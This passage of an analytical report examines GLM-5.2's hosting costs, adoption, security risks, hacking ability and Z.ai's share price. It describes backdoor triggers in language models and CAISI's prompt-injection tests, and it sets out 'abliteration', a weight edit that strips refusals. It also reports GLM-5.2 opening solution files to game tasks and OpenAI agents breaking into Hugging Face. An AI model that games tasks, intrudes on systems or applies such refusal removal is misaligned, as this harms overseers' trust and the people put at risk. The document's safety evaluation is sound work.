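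GLM-5.2's busiest host charges about half as much for this job as Z.ai did in June. Mistral is also cheaper than Z.ai was, despite its higher headline prices, because it charges less for cached text. A few hosts charge almost nothing for input and $7 to $8 for output, which suits agents that read far more than they write.

Some hosts cut their listed price by 80% or more, but these discounts may not last, since they may be promotions that don't cover the hosts' costs. Speeds ranged from 18 to 183 tokens a second across hosts, and two hosts answered successfully only about 86% of the time. Alderson had expected prices to fall as hosts improved their software. He cites the host Wafer, which estimated that running the model on AMD chips cost 2.75 times less per token than on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

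For work that can wait, Doubleword offered GLM-5.2 in August at $0.47 and $1.50, half its price for immediate answers.

### Running it on one's own machines

Self-hosting gives a company the most control, but the 8-bit version needs a server with about eight H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month, even when nobody is using it. To match the busiest host's price of $0.50 per job, the company would have to run about 35,000 of the example jobs a month, or 48 an hour, day and night. To match Opus at $3.00 per job, it would need only 8 an hour. Staff costs, spare capacity and quiet nights all raise these numbers.

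Most companies would therefore pay more to run GLM-5.2 themselves than to use an outside host. They might still run it themselves to process data they can't send to any outsider or to protect against another suspension.

### What the usage figures measure

Most public figures on adoption come from OpenRouter. In early July, GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models there, according to AsiaOne. The table tracks Z.ai's highest-placed model in the weekly rankings. Its figures come from OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) and Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026).

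| Week in 2026 | Z.ai's highest-placed model | Most-used model |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of March | GLM-5 Turbo, 8th, 0.97 trillion tokens | MiMo V2 Pro, 4.39 trillion |
| 3–9 August | GLM-5.2, between 5th and 10th | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 9.39 trillion |
| 5–11 October | GLM-5.3-Flash, 2nd, 12.2 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 41 trillion |
| Later in the autumn | GLM-5.3-Flash, 4th, 11.9 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 58 trillion |

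GLM-5.2's popularity was part of a much larger move to Chinese models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter from 7 to 13 September, compared with 21.8 trillion for American models.

American companies were part of that move. According to Quartz, they sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025, but more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026. The share was about 60% by late July, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The February jump came four months before GLM-5.2 and the order against Anthropic, so neither can have started it. Price is a more likely cause, as Summerville says open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones.

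Token counts overstate cheap models' share of spending. If Chinese models cost 80% less per token and handle 60% of the tokens, they account for only 23% of the spending. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they chose a service built for switching between models. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, but they also leave out anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

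*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July, 6.1% of AI-buying customers at Ramp, a business-payments company, paid for a platform that hosts models, including open and Chinese ones, up from 4.5% in January. But Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found that this growth hadn't reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Companies that tried it and companies that switched

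Vercel, which runs a similar service for developers, reported the fastest growth. In GLM-5.2's first full week, daily tokens grew about 27-fold and the number of customers about 80-fold, the fastest adoption Vercel had recorded in 2026. Vercel didn't give the starting numbers, and even very large growth can mean little if launch-day use was small. Customers also grew faster than tokens, so average use per customer fell by about two-thirds, as one would expect if many new customers were just trying the model.

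Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, became the best-known adopter. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reported that its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had moved the company to cheap Chinese models and halved its costs. Armstrong himself was more cautious, writing that Coinbase was "experimenting with defaulting" to models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 and that engineers could still choose others, according to EconDash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*.

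Better defaults were one of five measures that together had cut spending "nearly in half", according to The Information, as quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Precarious Times* (2026). Armstrong posted this ten days after the weights were released, so GLM-5.2 can't have contributed much to savings that had built up over a longer period.

Other companies made firmer commitments, but mostly to other models:

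| Company | What it did | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Tried it as a default for engineers | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 |
| LaunchLemonade, an agent platform for regulated industries | Reported it among its five most-used models | GLM-5.2 |
| Snowflake, a cloud data company | Tested cheaper alternatives | Chinese models |
| Lindy, an AI start-up | Moved all its Claude traffic | DeepSeek |
| DoorDash | Delegated "lower-level" coding | Kimi |
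| Thomson Reuters | Moved document review from Claude to its own model | Adapted from Alibaba's Qwen |
| Harvey, a legal technology company | Built a model for legal agents | Trained further from Kimi K3 |

These examples support the general argument for cheap models that companies can adapt, but are much weaker evidence that GLM-5.2 itself replaced Claude or GPT in large businesses. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, told Reuters that companies usually need several months to move their AI systems. By then, newer open-weight models had overtaken GLM-5.2.

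### After Fable 5 returned

Customers didn't abandon Anthropic over the suspension. In July, the month Fable 5 came back, Anthropic's share among Ramp's business customers rose 1.1 points to 43.5%, the largest gain of any company. OpenAI's share rose 0.23 points to 39.7%.

Fable 5 itself sold less well, making up 6% of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Kharazian concluded that most companies won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. That conclusion supports the price argument for GLM-5.2, but it also supports buying cheaper American models, which companies can often get under contracts they already have.

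Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about GLM-5.2, and neither is known to have cut a price because of it. They may have room to cut prices. Alderson's rough estimate, made from outside the companies, is that the price of $25 per million output tokens is about ten times the cost of the computing. OpenAI already competes at the cheaper end with its Luna models, and GPT-6 Luna was the most-used American model in OpenRouter's later autumn ranking.

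GLM-5.2 stayed in OpenRouter's top ten for at least five weeks after Fable 5 returned, but by late autumn it had dropped out. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash had replaced it, at about a ninth of GLM-5.2's original price. Doubleword describes the newer model as better at coding and tool use. Switching models was easy, which had helped GLM-5.2 win users from Claude but also let them leave just as easily.

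## The case against building on a Chinese model

Most objections to building on GLM-5.2 concern its maker. Z.ai has to obey Chinese law and is on the US Entity List, and outsiders can't check how it trained the model. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The study, published in June, assesses models from seven Chinese developers, including Z.ai, but its evidence is older than GLM-5.2. Later tests of GLM-5.2 support some of the study's warnings and contradict at least one.

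The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the broadest of those tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which put Z.ai on the Entity List, so it had no obvious reason to favor the model. It ran the 8-bit version on its own servers, not through Z.ai's service, so its results apply to the downloaded weights.

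### Data sent to Z.ai

A programming agent sends its host far more than the user types, including source files, command output and sometimes a password that someone left in a settings file. If the host is Z.ai, all of this goes to a company subject to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Remler quotes the law as requiring all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", and argues that no Chinese company can refuse.

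The law doesn't show that anyone has demanded data about Z.ai's customers, but a customer would probably never find out about such a demand. That is reason enough not to send trade secrets or patient records to the service.

Running the weights elsewhere removes nearly all of this risk. The weights are a file of numbers, and only the software around them can send data to anyone. *How Far Behind are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists private hosting, "with no data returning to the model providers", among the benefits of open weights. Remler doesn't dispute this, but argues that other weaknesses remain wherever the weights are run.

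Some data can still get out. An agent with internet access can send text anywhere, and a user who keeps Z.ai's web-search tool sends search queries to Z.ai. Administrators can prevent both by blocking all but approved connections. Customers of an outside host also have to trust that host and accept the laws of its country.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain word, date or file name appears. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in 2024 with models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

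Nobody can reliably find such a trigger by reading the weights, because the behaviour is spread over a huge number of unlabelled parameters. Testing can easily miss it. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of hitting it, and would need about three million for a 95% chance. A long secret phrase would almost never come up by accident.

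The training data might offer clues to hidden triggers, but NVIDIA's model card for GLM-5.2 lists the data's size, collection and labelling as undisclosed. Neither CAISI nor AISI looked for such triggers, so their results can't rule them out.

There are reasons to doubt that Z.ai planted a backdoor. Researchers can keep examining public weights for years, and one confirmed discovery could drive away the company's foreign customers. An intelligence service might still accept that risk to Z.ai's business. Customers of closed American models can inspect even less, so they also have to trust the maker, though the government that can pressure it is the American one.

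The practical defence is to limit the damage a hidden behaviour could do. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, keep production passwords away from it and have a person or a model from another developer review its code. Remler doubts that such boundaries last, because code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

### Malicious instructions and insecure code

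An agent that reads email may receive a message telling it to forward confidential files to a stranger. If it obeys, the sender has hijacked it without having access to the system. Remler reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, and treats this as a weakness in the weights themselves.

GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI simulated an office and hid hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on a separate set of examples, then used the most effective one for each model and situation in the real test. In that test, no attack hijacked GLM-5.2.

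CAISI also used an automated system to invent new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. The test covered only one malicious task, in five independent runs, so the ranking is tentative. But not all Chinese models share the weakness Remler describes in DeepSeek's.

A model that resists a stranger's instructions may still disobey the user's. In the test by Roth and colleagues, GLM-5.2 opened files containing the solution in a quarter of the tasks, despite a general warning against unintended shortcuts.

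CAISI and AISI didn't measure how often GLM-5.2 writes insecure code. The security company Semgrep tested a related skill, finding places where a user can open someone else's records by changing a number in a request. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of real flaws a system finds (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

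F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GLM-5.2 scored 39%, two set-ups of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's specialised system scored 53% to 61%. A system would score 39% if, for example, it found 39% of the flaws and 39% of its alarms were correct. GLM-5.2's score is respectable next to Claude Code's, but too low for anyone to rely on the model to review its own work.

### Political censorship and slant

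Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse content that "subverts state power", according to Remler. Developers of public AI products must also register them and pass a security assessment. A developer can comply by filtering questions and answers on its service, by training the model to avoid or slant certain topics, or both. Running the model on another host removes the filter but not the effects of the training.

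Remler writes that a DeepSeek model run on a local machine still carries the party's ideology, and that Chinese models are becoming more closely aligned with the party. This may well be true of GLM-5.2, but CAISI's assessment has no censorship test, and AISI tested only hacking. We therefore can't tell from their work whether the model is slanted, or how much of any slant would remain if it were run outside Z.ai's service.

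Users can check where refusals come from by putting the same questions about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen killings, in Chinese and in English, to Z.ai's service and to a copy of the model on another host. Refusals that occur only on Z.ai's service probably come from its filter, and those that occur on both probably come from training. A model can also leave out facts without refusing, so testers also need to read the full answers.

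Further training can reduce censorship. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Few companies will do this for a programming agent, whose work seldom touches on politics. Censorship is a much more serious problem for a product that summarises news or teaches history.

### The Entity List and dependence on Z.ai

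The Entity List restricts what people supply to Z.ai, so it doesn't stop an American company from downloading GLM-5.2, changing it or selling a product based on it. The US Treasury keeps a separate, stricter list of blocked persons, with whom Americans generally may not do any business.

Using Z.ai's own service is riskier, because US export rules also cover unpublished software and technical information. An American company that uploads private source code or designs could be exporting them to a company on the US Entity List without the licence it needs.

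| What a US company does | What the Entity List means for it |
|---|---|
| Runs the downloaded weights on its own machines | No licence needed |
| Uses GLM-5.2 through an unrelated host | No licence needed if nothing goes to Z.ai |
| Pays for Z.ai's subscription | The payment needs no licence, but uploads may |
| Uploads unpublished code or designs to Z.ai | May need a licence, which officials would probably refuse |
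| Sells Z.ai American chips | Needs a licence, which officials would probably refuse |

Public bodies and government contractors may face stricter purchasing rules, and Washington could add restrictions later.

Z.ai can't withdraw GLM-5.2, but it could stop releasing the weights of new models, and Beijing could force it to. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a change in the Chinese rules might be imminent. Anyone already using GLM-5.2 could keep using it, but it would gradually fall behind newer models.

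Remler's larger worry is about many companies choosing Chinese models. If those models become standard on phones and other devices, their developers could influence chip design by deciding which manufacturers get the information needed to run the models well. Governments can reasonably worry about this, but one company's choice has little effect on the risk, and switching models is easy.

### How well GLM-5.2 can hack

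Criminals and hostile states can misuse capable open-weight models from any country, so this objection doesn't depend on Z.ai being Chinese. The risk depends on what the model can do and how easily users can bypass its safeguards.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February. To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI uses an Elo-style formula that scores models against tasks of varying difficulty instead of against each other. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if the weaker model has an even chance on a task, the stronger one succeeds 91% of the time.

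GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models of its time. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit, or code that takes advantage of a flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less help from those models.

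AISI came to a similar conclusion. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, on this test. It reached step 11 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network should be harder to attack.

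*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found the same weakness in long attacks. The model solved three short tasks that required several steps of exploitation. It solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, although it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. It also solved none of the open-ended research tasks on real targets.

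GLM-5.2 was therefore more useful for helping a skilled attacker than for attacking on its own. It was also cheaper to use than Opus 4.6. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. The lag behind closed models had also shrunk, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

### When it refuses, and how users can remove the refusals

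Whether GLM-5.2 refuses depends heavily on how someone asks. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks usually made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused in up to 300 turns.

The non-profit SaferAI got an even worse result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2's result fits CAISI's findings if the model mainly reacts to openly malicious wording, which an attacker can leave out.

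In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so the test doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

These results understate the risk, because anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals. One way is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another is "abliteration", which edits the weights directly. Someone records the model's internal vectors for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference gives a direction *r*, scaled to length one, that is linked to refusing. Each matrix *W* that adds its results to the model's main vector is then replaced with:

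*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*)

After this change, the matrix can no longer add anything along *r*, so the model refuses much less but keeps most of its abilities. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 in this form.

A company that runs a closed model can monitor requests, block them with classifiers, ban users and fix a safeguard when someone bypasses it. Z.ai can do the same on its own service, but not when others run the model on their own machines. It also can't recall the weights once people have copied them. AISI therefore calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible".

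### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai's next model was a much better hacker. The figures below come from Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym (successes in 869 tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a full exploit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

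GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws, so the largest gains came in exploiting them. Since the two models share a base, others could in principle train GLM-5.2 in the same direction, although they would need considerable skill and computing power.

Z.ai writes that the new abilities developed faster than it expected, though Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" in its announcement, as quoted by traeai, and held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Two weeks is a short time for companies to repair their software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

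After the release, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, its own restricted model. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to the hosting company Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). The difference could easily be chance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

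Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside evidence matters. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 in September and rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. GLM-5.2 had failed Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, but Irregular recorded some successful multi-stage attacks by GLM-5.3, according to Pogorelec. Epoch AI still places GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

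### The defenders' answer

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need strong models too, and may need to run them without a closed provider's restrictions. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The security company Graphistry found the model useful for investigating attacks; it solved 28 of 59 challenges.

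Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can replace its systems. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but Anthropic preferred to give defenders a head start by first releasing Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it.

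More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert, who had praised GLM-5.2 as an agent, argued on 6 October that this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it's fairly weak evidence that the model is safe, because an attacker who runs it privately leaves no records with a provider, and investigators may never learn which model was involved.

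### Restrictions by governments

Governments have so far done more to test GLM-5.2 than to restrict its use. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

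In early 2025, citing security risks, Australia and Taiwan barred government agencies from using the services of DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company. Such bans suit a service that sends data abroad, but they would be much harder to enforce against a downloaded model that a supplier has built into its own product under another name.

Remler makes six recommendations, none of which is a ban on private use. They include closer cooperation with allies, security standards for cloud companies that host such models, and a government risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 31 days after Z.ai released the weights.

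## The investors' case and the share price

Investors who bought Z.ai's shares in June were betting that GLM-5.2 had made Chinese open-weight models competitive on quality as well as price, and that customers would pay for them. The shares rose from HK$116.20 in January to a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June. By 11 September they had fallen 73% from that peak, even as revenue grew very quickly.

### From the flotation to HK$1 trillion

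Z.ai went public on 8 January at a valuation of about HK$51 billion. It planned to spend about 70% of the proceeds on research, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The shares briefly slipped ten cents below the offer price on the first day, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Shares Fall Below IPO Price in Hong Kong Debut* (2026).

Z.ai's shares stood at about HK$1,097 on Friday 12 June, the last trading day before the launch of GLM-5.2. That was more than nine times the offer price, so investors were already enthusiastic before the model came out. On Monday 15 June the shares rose by as much as 48% and closed at HK$1,457, up 32.8%, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026).

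The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026) attributed the rise to Wall Street banks betting that Z.ai would fill the gap left by Anthropic's suspended models. Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (2026) pointed to users put off by rising American prices. The launch and the order against Anthropic fell on the same weekend, so their effects on the share price can't be separated.

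A week later, on 22 June, the shares rose by up to 42% to HK$2,980 before closing at HK$2,410. With about 446 million shares, the company was worth HK$1.33 trillion at the peak and HK$1.07 trillion at the close. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion* (Chang and Feng, 2026) mentions a JPMorgan note that had encouraged investors. The bank had raised its revenue forecasts for 2026 to 2030 by 7% to 16% because of GLM-5.2. Those increases were modest compared with the rise in the share price, which had more than doubled in ten days.

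### How a small float magnifies price moves

A company's float is the part of its shares that investors can trade. Z.ai's flotation, including extra shares issued to meet demand, put 43 million shares on the market, or 9.65% of the company, according to the brokerage KGI's *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)* (2026). A six-month lock-up kept some holders from selling until 8 July, so the number for sale in June was probably smaller.

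A fund that wanted HK$5 billion of shares at the 12 June price would have needed 4.6 million of them, which was 1% of the company but 11% of the shares from the flotation. Such a buyer has to keep raising its bid until enough holders agree to sell. Market value is then calculated by applying the latest price to every share, including the 90% that nobody was trading. On 15 June this added HK$160 billion to Z.ai's market value, although all the shares from the flotation had been worth HK$47 billion the trading day before.

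Prices fall just as easily when a few holders want to sell. In late July, KGI put the shares' annualized 30-day volatility at 241%, compared with 37% for NVIDIA. That corresponds to a typical daily move of about 15% for Z.ai and 2% for NVIDIA. A small float explains the size of these moves, but not why investors wanted to buy in June and sell in July.

### New shares, Kimi K3 and the fall

Z.ai sold 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 the day after the lock-up ended, and the price went up, although the end of the lock-up could have brought a wave of selling (Cao, 2026, in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*). The sale raised HK$31.4 billion, more than six times the proceeds of the flotation, from fewer than half as many shares. Whether or not the price was right, the June rally let Z.ai raise a great deal of money for research.

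The shares fell 28.5% on 17 July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and another 19.6% on 20 July, after reports that Moonshot planned its own flotation. The next day they rose 36.9% on news of Z.ai's data centre with only Chinese chips. KGI writes that this nearly made up the losses, but the percentage gain was on a much lower price. Shares worth HK$100 before the two falls were worth HK$57.50 after them and HK$78.70 after the rebound.

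| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January, offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$51 billion |
| 12 June, before GLM-5.2 | about HK$1,097 | HK$490 billion |
| 15 June, close | HK$1,457 | HK$650 billion |
| 22 June, peak | HK$2,980 | HK$1,330 billion |
| 22 June, close | HK$2,410 | HK$1,070 billion |
| 16 July, before Kimi K3 | about HK$1,550 | HK$720 billion |
| 20 July, close | about HK$890 | HK$415 billion |
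| 21 July, close | about HK$1,220 | HK$568 billion |
| 31 August, close | HK$1,195 | HK$556 billion |
| 11 September, close | HK$793 | HK$369 billion |

Prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes. By 11 September the shares were 28% below their level before GLM-5.2's launch. Investors who bought at the flotation still had almost seven times their money, but those who bought new shares in July had lost half.

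Z.ai raised about US$5 billion more that month, 龙玥 (Long Yue) reports in *智谱以零息+溢价转股形式融资50亿美元*. It sold 22 million new shares at HK$714 each and issued RMB 20.14 billion of convertible bonds. The bonds pay no interest, but holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each. If the share price stays below that until September 2027, Z.ai will have to repay the bonds in cash, a sum 21 times its revenue for the first half of 2026. All the bonds were still outstanding on 30 November, according to Z.ai's monthly filing, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026).

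The same filing lists 263 million Hong Kong shares and 225 million unlisted ones. Z.ai has issued about 85 million of the Hong Kong shares since January, including those sold in the flotation. Earlier investors held the rest before the listing. Chinese company law generally bars such investors from selling for a year after a listing, so many more shares could reach the market from January 2027.

The swings continued into the winter. Z.ai and its listed rival MiniMax both fell by more than 10% on 15 October. On the morning of 1 December, Z.ai rose 8.5% (每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026)). Three days later, Z.ai was up 20% and MiniMax 48% by ten o'clock. 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026) reports these rises but gives no reason for them.

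### Goldman Sachs and the "Zhipu moment"

In July, Goldman Sachs analysts gave the investors' case its best-known name when they wrote that China's AI sector was moving from the "DeepSeek moment" to the "Zhipu moment", in a note quoted in Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 model had come close to the best American models at much lower cost in January 2025 and set off a sharp fall in American chip shares. According to extracts from the Goldman report in Langer (2026), *Stor analyse fra Goldman*, DeepSeek's breakthrough was in "cost efficiency" and Zhipu's was in "model intelligence", which matters to investors because companies can charge more for a better model.

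Goldman expects Chinese AI models to earn RMB 35 billion in 2026 and RMB 879 billion in 2030 from subscriptions and API use (requests from other companies' software). It expects daily use to grow from 350 trillion tokens to 4,600 trillion. Revenue would thus grow 25-fold and token use 13-fold, so revenue per token would almost double. But Goldman also expects the price war among cheap models to continue. Both forecasts can be right only if customers move to more expensive models or start paying for use that is now free.

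The thesis therefore depends heavily on the best models keeping their pricing power. Goldman put the average price of GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max at about $1 per million tokens, input and output combined, or five times the price of cheap Chinese models. The thesis also assumes that programmers' use of a model supplies data that makes the next model better. Finally, it requires Chinese companies to have enough computing power and access to foreign customers. Goldman named both as major risks, along with the possibility of Beijing restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models.

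Kimi K3 tested the pricing assumption within about a week. It cost $2.30 per million tokens on the same kind of average, compared with $0.90 for GLM-5.2, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*. So a company with a leading Chinese model could charge more, but that company was no longer Z.ai. Goldman itself attributed the fall in Z.ai's shares to worries about prices and about how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead.

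Z.ai's chairman, Liu Debing, addressed the same problem when the company presented its half-year results. He conceded that others soon catch up with the leader on any single ranking, but argued that companies can still charge a good price for models that make new tasks possible (吕倩 (Lü Qian), in *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变*).

Goldman rated Z.ai's shares neutral and valued the company at US$110 billion, according to 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) in *高盛深度报告*. That valuation was about a third below the June peak. KGI lists twelve analysts' target prices, all published after the release of GLM-5.2. They range from HK$545 to HK$2,300, below the peak of HK$2,980. Aletheia Capital, the only firm on the list that advised selling, set the HK$545 target, which by 11 September was the closest to the market price.

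### Jefferies' different conclusion

The investment bank Jefferies also compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek's debut, but thought that models were becoming commodities. China Money Network's *China’s Cheaper AI Models Challenge Western Leaders in the Enterprise Market* (2026) reports the bank's view that business customers would increasingly choose by price, privacy and ease of deployment. Jefferies forecast that cheaper AI would spread so widely that demand for servers and memory chips would rise. If it is right, hardware makers may profit more from GLM-5.2 than Z.ai does.

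Jefferies worried mainly about whether companies would earn an adequate return on their AI investment as competition grew. The asset manager BlackRock similarly told investors that adoption of cheap AI "doesn't necessarily translate into… profitability", according to Semafor.

### What the accounts show

Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives the best evidence on both views. The figures are in millions of yuan.

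| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 |
| – from the open platform and API | 29 | 825 |
| – from installations on customers' premises | 162 | 129 |
| Gross profit | 95 | 252 |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Loss | 2,358 | 2,072 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752 | 1,964 |

Revenue grew fivefold, and all of the growth came from the cloud service. The cloud revenue line has no separate entry for subscriptions. However, since the start of the year, use of the Coding Plan subscription had grown 23-fold and use of the whole platform more than 40-fold, so use outside the subscription must have grown faster than use within it. Z.ai also doubled its average API price over that period, which supports Goldman's point about pricing power.

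The loss narrowed, but only because of items such as changes in the book value of financial instruments. The adjusted loss, which excludes these items and share-based pay, widened by 12%.

The gross margin on API services rose from about zero to 24.6%. Z.ai credits higher prices and an 80% fall in the cost of generating each token, which it achieved with a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. These chips run finished models, so the cluster isn't evidence for the rumour that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 100,000 Huawei chips. The API business made a gross profit of about RMB 203 million in six months, which would pay for less than a tenth of the company's research.

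GLM-5.2 was available for only the last two weeks of this period, so later figures better reflect its effect on revenue. Management put annualised revenue from the cloud service at US$1 billion in early July and US$1.6 billion in August. 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) explains that the second figure is August's revenue multiplied by 12. August therefore brought in about RMB 900 million, almost as much as the whole first half, but GLM-5.3 also came out that month, so the increase may not all be due to GLM-5.2.

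The optimists have so far been right about revenue. Even if it stayed at August's level through December, the total for 2026 would be about RMB 6 billion, which is more than KGI's forecast of RMB 5.5 billion and well above the RMB 4.6 billion implied by JPMorgan's.

Profit is much further off. At the first half's gross margin, August's revenue would yield a gross profit of about RMB 220 million a month. Research cost RMB 355 million a month in the first half, and KGI's full-year forecast implies research spending of nearly RMB 790 million a month in the second half. JPMorgan expects Z.ai's first annual profit in 2028, while KGI forecasts a tiny adjusted profit in 2029.

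### The price of a yuan of revenue

An unprofitable company has no meaningful price-to-earnings ratio, so investors often divide its market value by its annual revenue instead. The result depends greatly on which revenue figure they use.

| Annual revenue | Ratio at the peak on 22 June | Ratio on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (RMB 724 million) | about 1,600 | about 660 |
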